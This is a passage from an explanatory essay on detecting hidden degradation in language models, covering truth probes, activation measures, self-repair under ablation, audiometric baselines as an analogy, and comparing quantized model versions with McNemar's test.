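Here σ is the same S-shaped logistic function as in METR's time-horizon curve, and w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The model does not change. Researchers test the probe on new statements and usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a random true statement a higher value than a random false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

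Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether this separation survives changes in wording. They took statements from four datasets, including MMLU questions joined to one of their possible answers. They then added typing errors or stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar the new text was, they used perplexity:

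PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(uᵢ))

N is the number of tokens, and p(uᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to token i given the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Across ten models, the separation generally weakened as perplexity rose. On simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96, which then declined steadily. The researchers trained new probes on the altered text, so the decline did not come only from old probes failing on new material. Unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the decline either, because translation lowered the AUC sharply without raising perplexity.

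The decline was about as steep on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly as on the full set, so a correct answer is a poor guide to how well the separation will hold up when the wording changes. But Haller and colleagues chose these questions by the model's answers in ordinary benchmarking, so the model may also have answered more of the altered versions incorrectly. One of their three methods, which used no activations, was to ask the model whether each statement was true and compare the probabilities of the two replies. On the simple statements, this measure fell faster than the probes did, so a tester could have found the weakness from the model's output.

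### How spread out the activations are

A probe looks for one kind of information. Other measures describe the activations as a whole and need no labelled examples. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, calculated three of them for eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, using 100 ordinary prompts. The first, the entropy floor, is the model's lowest average uncertainty about the next token as it reads more of a prompt. The other two describe how many directions the activations use. If a share pᵢ of all the variation in the activations lies along direction i, and there are K directions, then:

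Effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ) / K

Participation ratio = 1 / (K · Σ pᵢ²)

The effective rank and the participation ratio both equal 1 when the variation is spread evenly over all directions, and both fall as it concentrates in a few. For four directions with 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the variation, they are 0.64 and 0.48 respectively.

Models with similar scores had different profiles. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B performed about equally well on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B's activations were concentrated in far fewer directions. It is unclear which pattern is healthier. In this study, models with more concentrated activations tended to score higher on benchmarks, but Chakraborty and colleagues also cite work in which a network's effective rank fell as it lost the ability to learn new tasks.

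The measures were also only weakly linked to performance. Of nine correlations between the three measures and three benchmarks, only one was statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. The entropy floor had a correlation of −0.80 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but this shrank to −0.29 after adjustment for model size. Larger models had lower entropy floors and gave better answers, so the entropy floor may have added little to what model size already predicted.

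### Correct answers under stress

Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, came closer to the question of hidden degradation because they examined only decisions that a model got right. They showed five small vision-language models a picture with two captions, one correct and one with a wrong object, attribute or relationship, and asked which matched the picture better. A decision counted only if the model chose the correct caption whichever came first, and the models did so for 79% to 85% of items.

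The researchers recorded the activations h just before the answer and compared them with reference activations h₊ for the correct caption:

S = 1 − cos(h, h₊)

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so S is zero if the direction has not changed. The control used a harmless rewording of the correct caption in place of the wrong one.

| Model | Shift from rewording | Shift from wrong caption | Difference |
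| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 0.065 | 0.133 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 0.136 | 0.266 | 0.129 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.0003 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.003 | 0.041 | 0.038 |

The wrong caption always caused the larger shift, and the difference remained after Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the model's confidence. A model has to process a wrong caption differently from a correct one to reject it, so a difference of zero would be more worrying. The researchers call the difference stress sensitivity, which makes it sound like a weakness, though they accept that a larger shift may reflect better discrimination. The shift would be a warning sign if models failed more often on items with large shifts when conditions got harder, but the researchers do not show this.

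### What a benchmark's probe can miss

A probe's reading also depends on the questions used to train it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, studied 50 models on three benchmarks: MMLU, MedQA (medical questions) and AGIEval (questions from exams for people). For each model and benchmark, they found the subspace, a small set of directions in the activations, that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. On the same benchmark, even unrelated models had similar subspaces, with a similarity of up to 0.87, against about 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces for different benchmarks were nearly at right angles, although those for benchmarks with similar demands overlapped somewhat.

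A probe trained on MMLU would therefore capture little of the processing that matters for MedQA. If compression damaged only the directions needed for MedQA, the MMLU probe and the MMLU score could both look normal. Recording every activation does not solve this, because researchers still have to decide which patterns to look for.

Kim and Lee also found that probes were at least as accurate as the models' own answers. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) reports that probes identified correct answers much more accurately than the models' own scores for the options did. A model may therefore answer wrongly because it fails to report information that is still present in its activations, which would be a different fault from losing the information.

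A poor result from a linear probe may mean only that the probe is too simple. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tried to predict from activations whether partly trained models would solve particular problems. A linear probe had an average AUC of 0.58, while a small neural network reached 0.79 with the same kind of information.

### Information that hardly affects the answer

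A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe found. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then applied the probes to other models. They used 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

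Usama and Chang then removed the directions that predicted correctness. This changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 main models had solved, and 5.5% on 224 problems that at least ten models had solved. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but mostly do not use it.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. A probe that beats guessing by about three percentage points has detected little, so removing what it detected should have little effect. Five problems and 14 models give at most 70 answers, and 1.5% of 70 is about one answer. The models may also have encoded the same information in directions that the researchers did not remove.

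Their results are more useful as a warning against treating similar activations as a sign of quality. They compared models using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1. Networks with random weights, which cannot answer anything, were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Except in mathematics, the trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed than on those that most of them solved.

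In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that a model can hold information without using it fully. They assigned fruits to the points of a grid and gave a model a list of the fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring points. The model then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Accuracy improved when the prompt also contained worked examples from grids with the fruits in different places. But a probe that predicted which fruits were neighbours did about equally well with and without the examples, so the model had apparently built a map of the grid in both cases.

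To test whether the map affected the answers, the researchers compared the damage from erasing the directions that encoded it with the damage from erasing the same number of random directions. Erasing the map did more damage when the prompt contained worked examples, so the model must have relied on the map more then.

The examples also changed the directions that encoded the map. Probes trained on activations with examples could not properly read the map from activations without them. Anyone comparing a model before and after compression could run into both problems. The old probe may give a low reading only because the information has moved, while a newly trained probe may give a normal reading even though the model no longer uses the information.

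### Later layers that make up for a disabled one

Disabling part of a model can understate how much that part matters, because other parts can make up for the loss. Researchers first described this in 2022 in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They disabled the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, one at a time by replacing each layer's output with the output it gave for a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the model's preferred answer, and layers that normally reduced support for that answer reduced it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost support.

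Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled smaller parts, single attention heads, while models read ordinary text. They measured the effect on the correct token's logit, the score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities:

Self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

DE is the head's direct contribution to that logit, and Δ is the change after the head is disabled. If a head contributed 0.5 and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next.

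Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from normalisation, a step that divides the activations by their overall size. Disabling a head usually reduces that size, so the division leaves everything else larger. This is a little like central gain in the brain, but it happens within a single calculation and requires no lasting change in the network.

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that the other parts are not responding to damage at all. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion weights that had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, the researchers adjusted its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They then measured how much another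 part of the network contributed to the correct verdict:

E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Suppose "own" is 0 and γ is −2. The part lowers support for the correct verdict by 2 in the intact model, has no effect when λ is 0, and raises support by 2 when the signal is reversed. Switching the signal off therefore raises the part's contribution by 2, because the part no longer counteracts the signal. A researcher who ran only that test might think the part was compensating for the lost signal.

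Of the 81 parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The straight lines also predicted results at signal strengths not used to fit them. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect. This is far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, perhaps because reversing a signal changes the size of the activations less than removing a whole head does. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, which had a one-word answer, so the explanation may not extend to long reasoning.

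Whatever the cause, a small change in the answers does not prove that a disabled part was unimportant, which is another reason to be cautious about Usama and Chang's low percentages. Matsutani and colleagues accounted for this by training a new probe after each erasure and erasing again, for up to 20 rounds.

### Weights that tolerate less change

Researchers can disturb the weights as well as the activations. Wang and Bagci did this to find out which tasks fail first. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did it to compare models trained for different lengths of time. They trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, then added the same amount of random noise to the weights. Longer training made the intact models better at predicting text but also increased the harm from the noise.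 Beyond a certain point, models with more training did worse after the noise was added than those with less.

A simplified network that learns one feature of its data at a time, starting with the strongest, shows how this can happen. Learning a feature of strength s reduces the error by s², but it also gives the noise something more to disrupt. Once the noise is added, the net change in error from learning that feature is at least:

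(c − s) · s

The constant c increases with the amount of noise and the width of the network. If c is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 1 can reduce the error by up to 0.5, but learning a feature of strength 0.2 raises the error by at least 0.06. That weaker feature would have reduced the error with undisturbed weights.

Fine-tuning can do similar harm. OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, improved on standard tests throughout its initial training. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2 to 3% lower on several tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. The two versions came from different points in one training run and their learning rates also differed, so the amount of text may not be the only cause. The experiments with small models avoided this problem. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in the larger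 OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens.

This fragility is hidden in that ordinary scores keep rising while it grows. But the unaltered model processes text better than before, so the fragility is not hidden degradation. It harms performance only if someone changes the weights, as developers usually do when they fine-tune or compress a model.

### Checking a probe against known damage

Wave I, the auditory nerve's response to sound, is also an indirect measure. Kujawa and Liberman could check it against synapse counts in mice, but nobody has an equivalent count for a language model.

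Interventions are a partial substitute. By erasing the map of the grid, Matsutani and colleagues showed that their probe had found something that affected the answers. Erasing information is a good way to check whether a model uses it, but a model that uses it less may have found another way to do the task.

Researchers could also damage a model deliberately and see whether the probe's reading falls. They would know exactly which weights they had changed, but not how much harm the change had done. For example, two of Felicio's pruning methods disturbed a model's output probabilities equally but had opposite effects on its mathematics score. Changing half the weights in a model can improve it, whereas losing half the synapses in part of a healthy ear is damage by any reasonable definition.

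The most convincing check would be to compress a model in several ways, keep the versions whose benchmark scores held up, and test whether a probe could predict which of them did worse on a stress test. None of the probe studies above did this. Haller and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues changed the input but not the model, while Chakraborty and colleagues compared models that were not versions of the same original.

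## Models have no fixed healthy baseline

The clearest cases of damage so far came from comparisons with an undamaged system of the same kind. Kujawa and Liberman could compare exposed mice with unexposed ones, and people who compress a language model can compare it with the original. An audiologist often has no earlier test for a new patient, but can still compare the patient's thresholds with the audiogram's zero, the norm for healthy young ears. Nobody has an equivalent zero for language models. The audiogram's history suggests that establishing one would be hard, since audiologists took about 40 years to settle where zero should be even though they agreed on what to measure.

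### How audiologists chose their zero

In the 1920s, the physicist Harvey Fletcher recorded people's hearing thresholds as sound pressure levels. *The Quest for Audiometric Zero* (Canadian Audiologist, 2020), by the audiologist James Jerger, describes how a rival system was adopted instead. Edmund Prince Fowler, an ear specialist, wanted to express hearing loss as a percentage, so he proposed measuring people against the average normal threshold at each frequency. Nobody knew what that average was, so for years clinicians tested a few people who had no complaints about their hearing and calibrated their own machines to the results.

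In 1935 the US Public Health Service commissioned an epidemiologist, Willis Beasley, to survey hearing across the country, and his averages became the American Standard. After the Second World War, British researchers ran their own survey. They expected to confirm Beasley's figures but found that people heard about 10 dB better at all frequencies. A Japanese survey agreed with the British one. Nobody could find a mistake in the equipment or data in any of the three surveys.

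Aram Glorig, another American ear specialist, tried to solve the puzzle at the Wisconsin State Fair. In 1954 his team tested 3,500 people using exactly Beasley's procedure and got the same results he had. A year later they went back with a newer procedure for finding thresholds, and the results were about 10 dB better, in line with those from Britain and Japan. Fairgoers' hearing had presumably not improved in a year, so the older procedure had missed quiet tones that people could hear.

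The international standards body adopted the lower zero in 1964, and the American one did so in 1969. A person with a threshold of 15 dB on the old American scale had a threshold of about 25 dB on the new one. That is outside the range WHO currently considers normal, although the person's hearing had not changed.

ISO's *Standard Reference Zero for the Calibration of Pure-Tone Audiometers* (1964) sets zero at the most common threshold among "otologically normal" people aged 18 to 30. These are people in normal health who have no sign of ear disease, no wax in the ear canal and no history of undue exposure to noise. The published values are based on 15 sets of measurements from 1950 to 1961. Researchers chose people who seemed healthy by criteria other than their thresholds and then measured their hearing, so zero is not the average for the whole population.

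The norm has lasted because human ears share an anatomy that hardly changes from one generation to the next. According to Jerger, the 2018 version of the American standard has essentially the same values as the 1969 version. Shared anatomy also gives researchers a norm for the nerve, so they can estimate how many connections a preserved ear has lost.

### Adjusting for age

Most people's hearing gets worse with age, so a norm based on young people makes many healthy older people look impaired. ISO's *Acoustics — Statistical distribution of hearing thresholds related to age and gender* (2017) therefore gives the expected thresholds of otologically normal people aged 18 to 80. According to *What is ISO 7029?*, an explanation of the standard, people also use it to estimate how much hearing someone has lost to noise.

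Suppose a 60-year-old factory worker has a threshold of 40 dB at 4,000 hertz, and the median for healthy people of that age and sex is 25 dB. The worker has lost 40 dB relative to young adults and 15 dB relative to healthy peers, and an investigator might attribute the 15 dB to the factory.

This subtraction works only if the worker resembles the people used to set the norm in every other way. Dobie (2009), in *Occupational Noise Exposure and Age Correction*, criticises a study of 68 patients at a hearing clinic which concluded, oddly, that noise did more damage at 2,000 hertz than at higher frequencies and that the damage shrank as people got older. Dobie points out that people who go to a hearing clinic probably hear worse than others of their age, especially at 2,000 hertz. That difference could have looked like noise damage in the study.

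### A person's own earlier audiogram

Comparing a person's hearing with their own earlier hearing avoids this problem. American employers must do this for workers whose noise exposure averages 85 dB or more over eight hours. *Occupational noise exposure*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, usually gives the employer six months from the first such exposure to record a baseline audiogram, after the worker has spent at least 14 hours away from workplace noise. The worker then takes a new test every year. A "standard threshold shift" is an average worsening from the baseline of 10 dB or more at 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz in either ear.

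If a worker's thresholds at those frequencies go from 0, 0 and 5 dB to 10, 10 and 20 dB, the average shift is 11.7 dB and the employer has to act. Yet all three new thresholds are normal by WHO's definition. Spankovich and Le Prell warned that a normal audiogram could conceal this kind of loss.

Even with a baseline, someone has to decide how large a change counts. The employer may subtract the expected effect of ageing before applying the legal 10 dB rule. NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, recommends acting on a 15 dB change at any one frequency, without adjusting for age. In a comparison cited in *Classification of audiograms in the prevention of noise-induced hearing loss*, the legal rule detected 64 shifts without the age adjustment, and 26 with it, for every 100 that the NIOSH method detected.

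The legal rule also lets an employer stop requiring ear protection if a later test shows that the threshold shift has gone away and the worker's average exposure is below 90 dB. But thresholds also recovered in Kujawa and Liberman's mice despite the lost synapses, so a baseline helps only if the test can detect the damage.

### Cut-offs and missing norms

The boundary between normal and impaired hearing has also moved. According to *Hearing loss grades and the International classification of functioning, disability and health* (Olusanya, Davis and Hoffman, 2019), WHO's limit for normal hearing was 25 dB, although its own experts had remarked in 1991 that people with thresholds of 15 to 20 dB might have problems. Olusanya and colleagues found no scientific basis for the uneven steps between WHO's grades of impairment. In 2008 another expert group proposed a limit of 20 dB and even steps of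 15 dB. WHO now uses the 20 dB limit, but all 21 studies of hidden hearing loss reviewed by Shenoy and colleagues allowed volunteers to have thresholds of up to 25 dB. Some of those volunteers might therefore have had mild hearing loss by WHO's current definition.

The 2008 group had practical reasons for its choice. People with thresholds below 20 dB rarely need or benefit from hearing aids. In one survey of 556,026 hearing aids, only 2.7% went to people in that range. The limit therefore depends on what people can do with their hearing as well as on how healthy ears perform.

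Suprathreshold tests have norms too, but each norm is specific to one test. In *Validation of the Adaptive Danish Sentence Test (DAST)*, Kressner, Jensen-Rico and colleagues (2026) measured how loud sentences had to be, relative to background noise, for 20 Danish listeners with normal hearing to understand them. Those figures would not apply to an English test or to a different kind of noise. *The International Standard Set of Outcome Measures for the Assessment of Hearing*, which covers people with an inherited condition that makes bones fragile, specifies the frequencies for tone tests in detail. It recommends testing speech in noise for people who use hearing aids, but doesn't choose a test because so many exist.

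A deeper problem is how researchers choose the healthy listeners. *Supplementary use of broadband absorbance measurements for classification of normal hearing* points out that even the international standard for speech tests defines normal hearing entirely by tone thresholds, a definition that a person with hidden hearing loss meets. If a few such people end up in the reference group, the norm will be too lenient for detecting hidden hearing loss.

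Electrical measures vary too much between people for a simple cut-off. *Acute Recreational Noise-Induced Cochlear Synaptic Dysfunction in Humans With Normal Hearing* avoided this problem by following the same young adults over time, and detected a temporary drop in wave I, the auditory nerve's response, one day after loud recreational noise. A patient who first sees an audiologist after the damage usually has no earlier recording to compare. *Exploring Electrode Placements to Optimize the Identification and Measurement* calls for standard indirect measures of synapse loss so that researchers can at least compare their findings.

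### The original model as a reference

The original model is a good reference for a compressed one, because any difference beyond chance must come from the compression. There is also a good reference for detecting faults in the software and hardware that run a model, because engineers can run the same weights on a system that works.

But the original model can have faults of its own. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on MMLU, with instructions to give only the letter of each answer. The model often started reasoning instead, and the scoring software then marked it wrong even when it seemed to know the answer. Across 28 compressed versions, those that differed more from the original tended to score higher on this benchmark, perhaps because some of them followed the instruction more often. A tester who regarded the original as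 healthy would have to count these higher scores as a departure from health.

### An earlier release as a reference

Newly trained models also have predecessors, but developers usually change the training data and methods between releases, and often the model's size. A new release is supposed to behave differently from its predecessor, whereas compression is supposed to leave behaviour alone, so any change it causes is unwanted.

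*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) counts negative flips, answers that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

Negative flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right)

Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 930. With a negative flip rate of 3%, the new model has lost 27 of the old model's correct answers and gained 57 others. The 27 losses may matter to someone whose work depends on those questions, but it would be strange to call the new model degraded because of them. The study found no signal that predicted in every case which answers a new model would lose.

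The number of losses also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query. It counted a regression whenever the old model had agreed exactly with a human judge and the new one did not. In nearly all model families, a prompt called EXAM produced far more regressions than one called UMBRELA. Developers often write prompts to suit their current model, so a new model may do worse only because the prompt no longer suits it.

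Some apparent losses are changes of style. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared how often three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 met particular requirements. The newer version did worse in 22.9% of cases. When the prompt did not ask for these things, one GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A shop that used the model to write product descriptions might well have called this a decline, while a novelist would probably not have noticed it.

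Testers can also miss a gradual loss if they compare each model only with the one before. If a test can detect only drops of 2 points or more, and each of five releases loses 1.5 points on some task, the total loss of 7.5 points won't show up in any single comparison. The American workplace rule limits this problem by keeping the original baseline until an audiologist or doctor decides to replace it. That makes sense for a worker, who keeps the same ears, but a developer may have no reason to want the fifth model to resemble the first.

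### Other models, people and written specifications

Audiologists built their norm from many healthy people, but it isn't clear which answers a norm built from many models should contain. Yang and Wang found that models with similar scores can disagree on a large share of questions. Models also differ internally. Gromov and colleagues could remove a much larger share of the layers from some families of models than from others before MMLU scores fell. Language models therefore have no normal number of working layers comparable to the normal number of synapses in a young human ear.

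Choosing which models to include in the norm would also be difficult. ISO could exclude people with ear disease because doctors can recognise it without an audiogram. Nobody can recognise a healthy model independently of its test scores, and if testers excluded models with low scores, the norm would amount to a minimum score on existing benchmarks. The norm would also go out of date quickly, whereas the zero on an audiogram has barely changed since 1969.

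Human performance changes less, but it describes a different system. On the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models were right more often than people, so such a model could lose several points and still do better than people. Human results are useful for deciding whether a task is reasonable, and sometimes whether a model is good enough to replace or assist a person, but they don't show whether the model has lost an ability.

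With a written specification, testers can judge a model without comparing it to another system. If a company requires a model to follow its formatting instructions in 99% of conversations, testers can check a newly trained model against that figure. But a specification covers only what someone thought to include. *What Prompts Don't Say* reports that after an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements left out of the prompt, almost twice the share for stated requirements. Users may not realise they rely on unstated behaviour until it changes.

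Specifications also describe how a model should behave, but not what its activations should look like. Several internal patterns might produce the same good answers, and nobody knows how to specify which is sound. Engineers could have checked Anthropic's faulty token-picking software against an exact rule, but they have no such rule for a model's weights.

### When a version changes without getting worse

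Even with an ideal reference, a tester has to decide whether a difference from it is a loss. Nikolić and colleagues investigated this because anyone who wants to run an open model on their own computer has to choose among compressed versions, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alone has hundreds. Testing them all on benchmarks takes a lot of compute, so people often compare each version's KL divergence from the original and assume that lower is better.

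The researchers tested 28 quantized versions of that model and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a programming model. They measured KL divergence on Wikipedia text and averaged each version's scores on tests of coding, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. They calculated rank correlations between divergence and average score, which are −1 if every increase in divergence goes with a lower score and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

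| Versions compared | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.72 (28 versions) | −0.86 (41 versions) |
| Far from the original | −0.80 (11 versions) | −0.94 (25 versions) |
| Close to the original | 0.00 (17 versions) | −0.24 (16 versions) |

"Close" means a KL divergence of at most 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. KL divergence is therefore useful for identifying badly damaged versions, most of which had been compressed to two or three bits per weight. It was little or no help in finding the best of the versions that people would consider using.

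To explain this, Nikolić and colleagues split the flips into gains, which only the compressed version gets right, and losses, which only the original gets right. If a benchmark has N questions, "vol" is the total number of flips and f is the share of them that are gains, then:

score = original score + vol · (2f − 1) / N

There are vol · f gains and vol · (1 − f) losses, so the net change in correct answers is vol · (2f − 1). The table applies this formula to four hypothetical versions of a model that originally answered 400 of 500 questions correctly (80%).

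| Version | Flips | Gains | Losses | f | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 78.8% |
| B | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.50 | 80.0% |
| C | 60 | 33 | 27 | 0.55 | 81.2% |
| D | 200 | 40 | 160 | 0.20 | 56.0% |

Version A is closest to the original but scores lower than B and C because most of its few changes are for the worse. Version D shows why KL divergence works for heavily damaged models, which have many changes, most of them harmful.

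The real versions fitted this pattern. Among those close to the original, KL divergence correlated with the number of flips at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with f, the share of flips that were gains, were only −0.14 and −0.41, and neither was statistically significant. Including the damaged versions strengthened those correlations to −0.70 and −0.86.

Nikolić and colleagues also tried KL divergence on individual programming problems. They paired one Qwen version with each of five others and looked at the problems that only one of the two had solved. The version with the lower divergence on a problem was the one that had solved it only 42 to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They suggest that this is because many different programs can do the same job, whereas a small deviation in a mathematical solution can spoil everything after it, but they did not test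 this explanation directly.

### How strong the evidence is

The cut-off for "close" partly guarantees the result, because the researchers chose it so that the correlation below it would not be significant. They therefore repeated the analysis with all versions keeping at least 99% of the original's average score. The correlations were again weak, at −0.07 for Qwen and −0.23 for Devstral. But this check has a similar weakness, since versions with nearly the same score are hard to rank by any measure. The samples were also small. For the 17 Qwen versions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.53 to 0.54, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible.

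Chance could explain much of the remaining variation in scores. Two Devstral versions from different publishers had the same number of bits per weight and the same KL divergence, 0.0027, yet one averaged 71.1% and the other 69.7%. All 16 versions close to the original scored between 69.0% and 71.1%. In the imaginary example, if each of version C's 60 flips were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, its score would typically vary by about 1.5 points, so its improvement of 1.2 points could easily be luck.

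The researchers also have a commercial interest, because they work at ByteShape, which published some of the versions they tested, including the Qwen version with the highest average score. That version scored 73.1% with a KL divergence of 0.050, while the version closest to the original scored 72.4% with a divergence of 0.008. Without ByteShape's two versions, the published scores of the other 15 close Qwen versions give a correlation of about −0.27 instead of zero. This is still too weak to be significant and is similar to the result for Devstral, where none of the 16 close versions came from ByteShape. The main conclusion still holds, but the relationship is better described as weak than as nonexistent.

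In one exception, Qwen versions further from the original tended to score lower on school mathematics problems presented as pictures, with a correlation of −0.51 even among versions close to the original. Unlike in nearly all the other tests, the researchers let the models reason at length before answering. With so many correlations, one this large may be a coincidence, but it would also fit the experiments on pruned models, in which long reasoning suffered before multiple-choice scores did. A version that matches the original on quick answers may still be worse at tasks that need long reasoning.

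### What it means to call a model degraded

"Degraded" has no meaning for a newly trained model, because a loss requires an earlier state in which the system worked better, or at least a population of similar systems that work better. A new model that fails a stress test may never have been able to pass it, so calling the failure damage would suggest a cause that may not exist. Audiologists can say that a child was born with impaired hearing because they know how other children hear, but a new model has no comparable group of models to measure it against.

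The opposing view is that the standard should come from what the model is for. A smoke alarm that leaves the factory unable to detect smoke is faulty even though it never worked. A company that wants a model to check long contracts can reasonably call the model inadequate if it misses clauses it would spot on a single page. Audiologists already partly follow this approach. The 2008 expert group considered who benefits from hearing aids, and its grades describe how well people follow conversation in quiet and noisy places.

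A language model has many purposes, which weakens this view. The GPT-4o update that made text harder to skim was worse for some users and irrelevant to others. A standard based on purpose also applies only to what a model does, so it cannot establish whether the model's internal processing is sound.

People can judge a new model by its purpose without any reference model, as the purpose-based view holds. But it seems clearer to call a model that falls short of its purpose inadequate and to reserve "degraded" for a loss, just as a smoke alarm that never worked is defective rather than degraded. Purpose still matters for identifying a loss, because Nikolić and colleagues' results show that distance from the original isn't enough. A usable definition therefore needs both a reference model and a purpose. A model has degraded for a named use if it does that task worse than a named reference model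 does, by more than chance would explain. The degradation is hidden if the usual test scores do not show it.

By this definition, Claude Code in spring 2026 had degraded at long programming sessions relative to the same product a few weeks earlier. AReaL-boba-RL-7B had degraded at answering nine mathematics problems at once, relative to the model its developers started from, but had improved at harder competition problems. The question of whether a newly trained model has degraded usually has no answer unless its developer kept copies from earlier in training, like the two copies of OLMo-1B that Springer and colleagues compared. An unusual pattern of activations could be evidence of degradation if researchers showed that models with that pattern go on to do worse, but it would not count as degradation itself.

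## Designing an evaluation that could detect hidden degradation

Suppose a law firm uses an open-weight model to answer questions about contracts and wants to switch to a 4-bit version that runs on cheaper hardware. The firm could test the new version for hidden degradation in seven steps.

1. Name the suspected change. Here it is the rounding of the weights, which might make the model miss clauses in long contracts.
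2. Fix a reference model, in this case the original 16-bit version.
3. Choose tasks the reference does well, such as 1,000 questions about clauses, each asked with only the relevant page.
4. Raise the load in graded steps by putting the same page into contracts of 10, 50 and 200 pages.
5. Compare the two versions' answers item by item at each step.
6. Check internal measures, such as output probabilities and probes.
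7. Look at real use, including how often lawyers have to correct the answers.

The firm also needs one control to measure how many answers change by chance and another to check that the test can detect a loss.

### Changing only one thing

Comparisons between a compressed model and its original often change more than the weights. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) points out that testers often run the compressed version on one inference engine (the software that runs the model) and the original on another. Smaller differences are easy to overlook. One release of a widely used software library calculated certain layers differently depending on which other packages the computer could load, and it did not report which method it had used.

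*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7% on a group of benchmarks, while the original scored 57.2%. The drop was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the same version on a different engine, so they suspected a bug in the first one. Such a bug would still be a serious problem for anyone using that engine, but a better compression method would not fix it.

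### Easy questions under increasing load

If the reference model does a task badly, many answers may change without real loss. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, a small model that picks one of several named options. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its choices on questions like those in its training data and 21.4% on unfamiliar questions from public benchmarks. But the original Laya was close to guessing on the unfamiliar questions, so many of those changes probably replaced one guess with another.

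Very easy tasks can hide degradation. With one 4-bit method, Dutta and colleagues found flips on 8 to 16% of MMLU questions but only 3 to 6% of questions in PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. The firm should therefore start with questions the reference can answer and add load until the reference begins to make mistakes. If the reference is only guessing, the load is too high. Testing at several levels of load also helps to rule out chance, because a real effect of load should usually grow as the contracts get longer.

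The firm should write down its questions, load levels and criteria before it sees any results. Blagojevich and Sunderland recorded five predictions in advance, and two were wrong. One of the wrong predictions was that an 8-bit version would differ from the original no more than the original differs from itself after a restart.

### Counting answers that got worse and better

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this kind of comparison in 1947. If b answers got worse and c got better, the statistic is:

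χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Questions that both versions got right, or both got wrong, drop out. If the compressed version is no worse overall, each changed answer is equally likely to go in either direction, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. These are imaginary results for the firm's 1,000 questions:

| | Relevant page only | 200-page contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original correct | 850 | 780 |
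| 4-bit version correct | 845 | 730 |
| Answers that got worse (b) | 45 | 90 |
| Answers that got better (c) | 40 | 40 |
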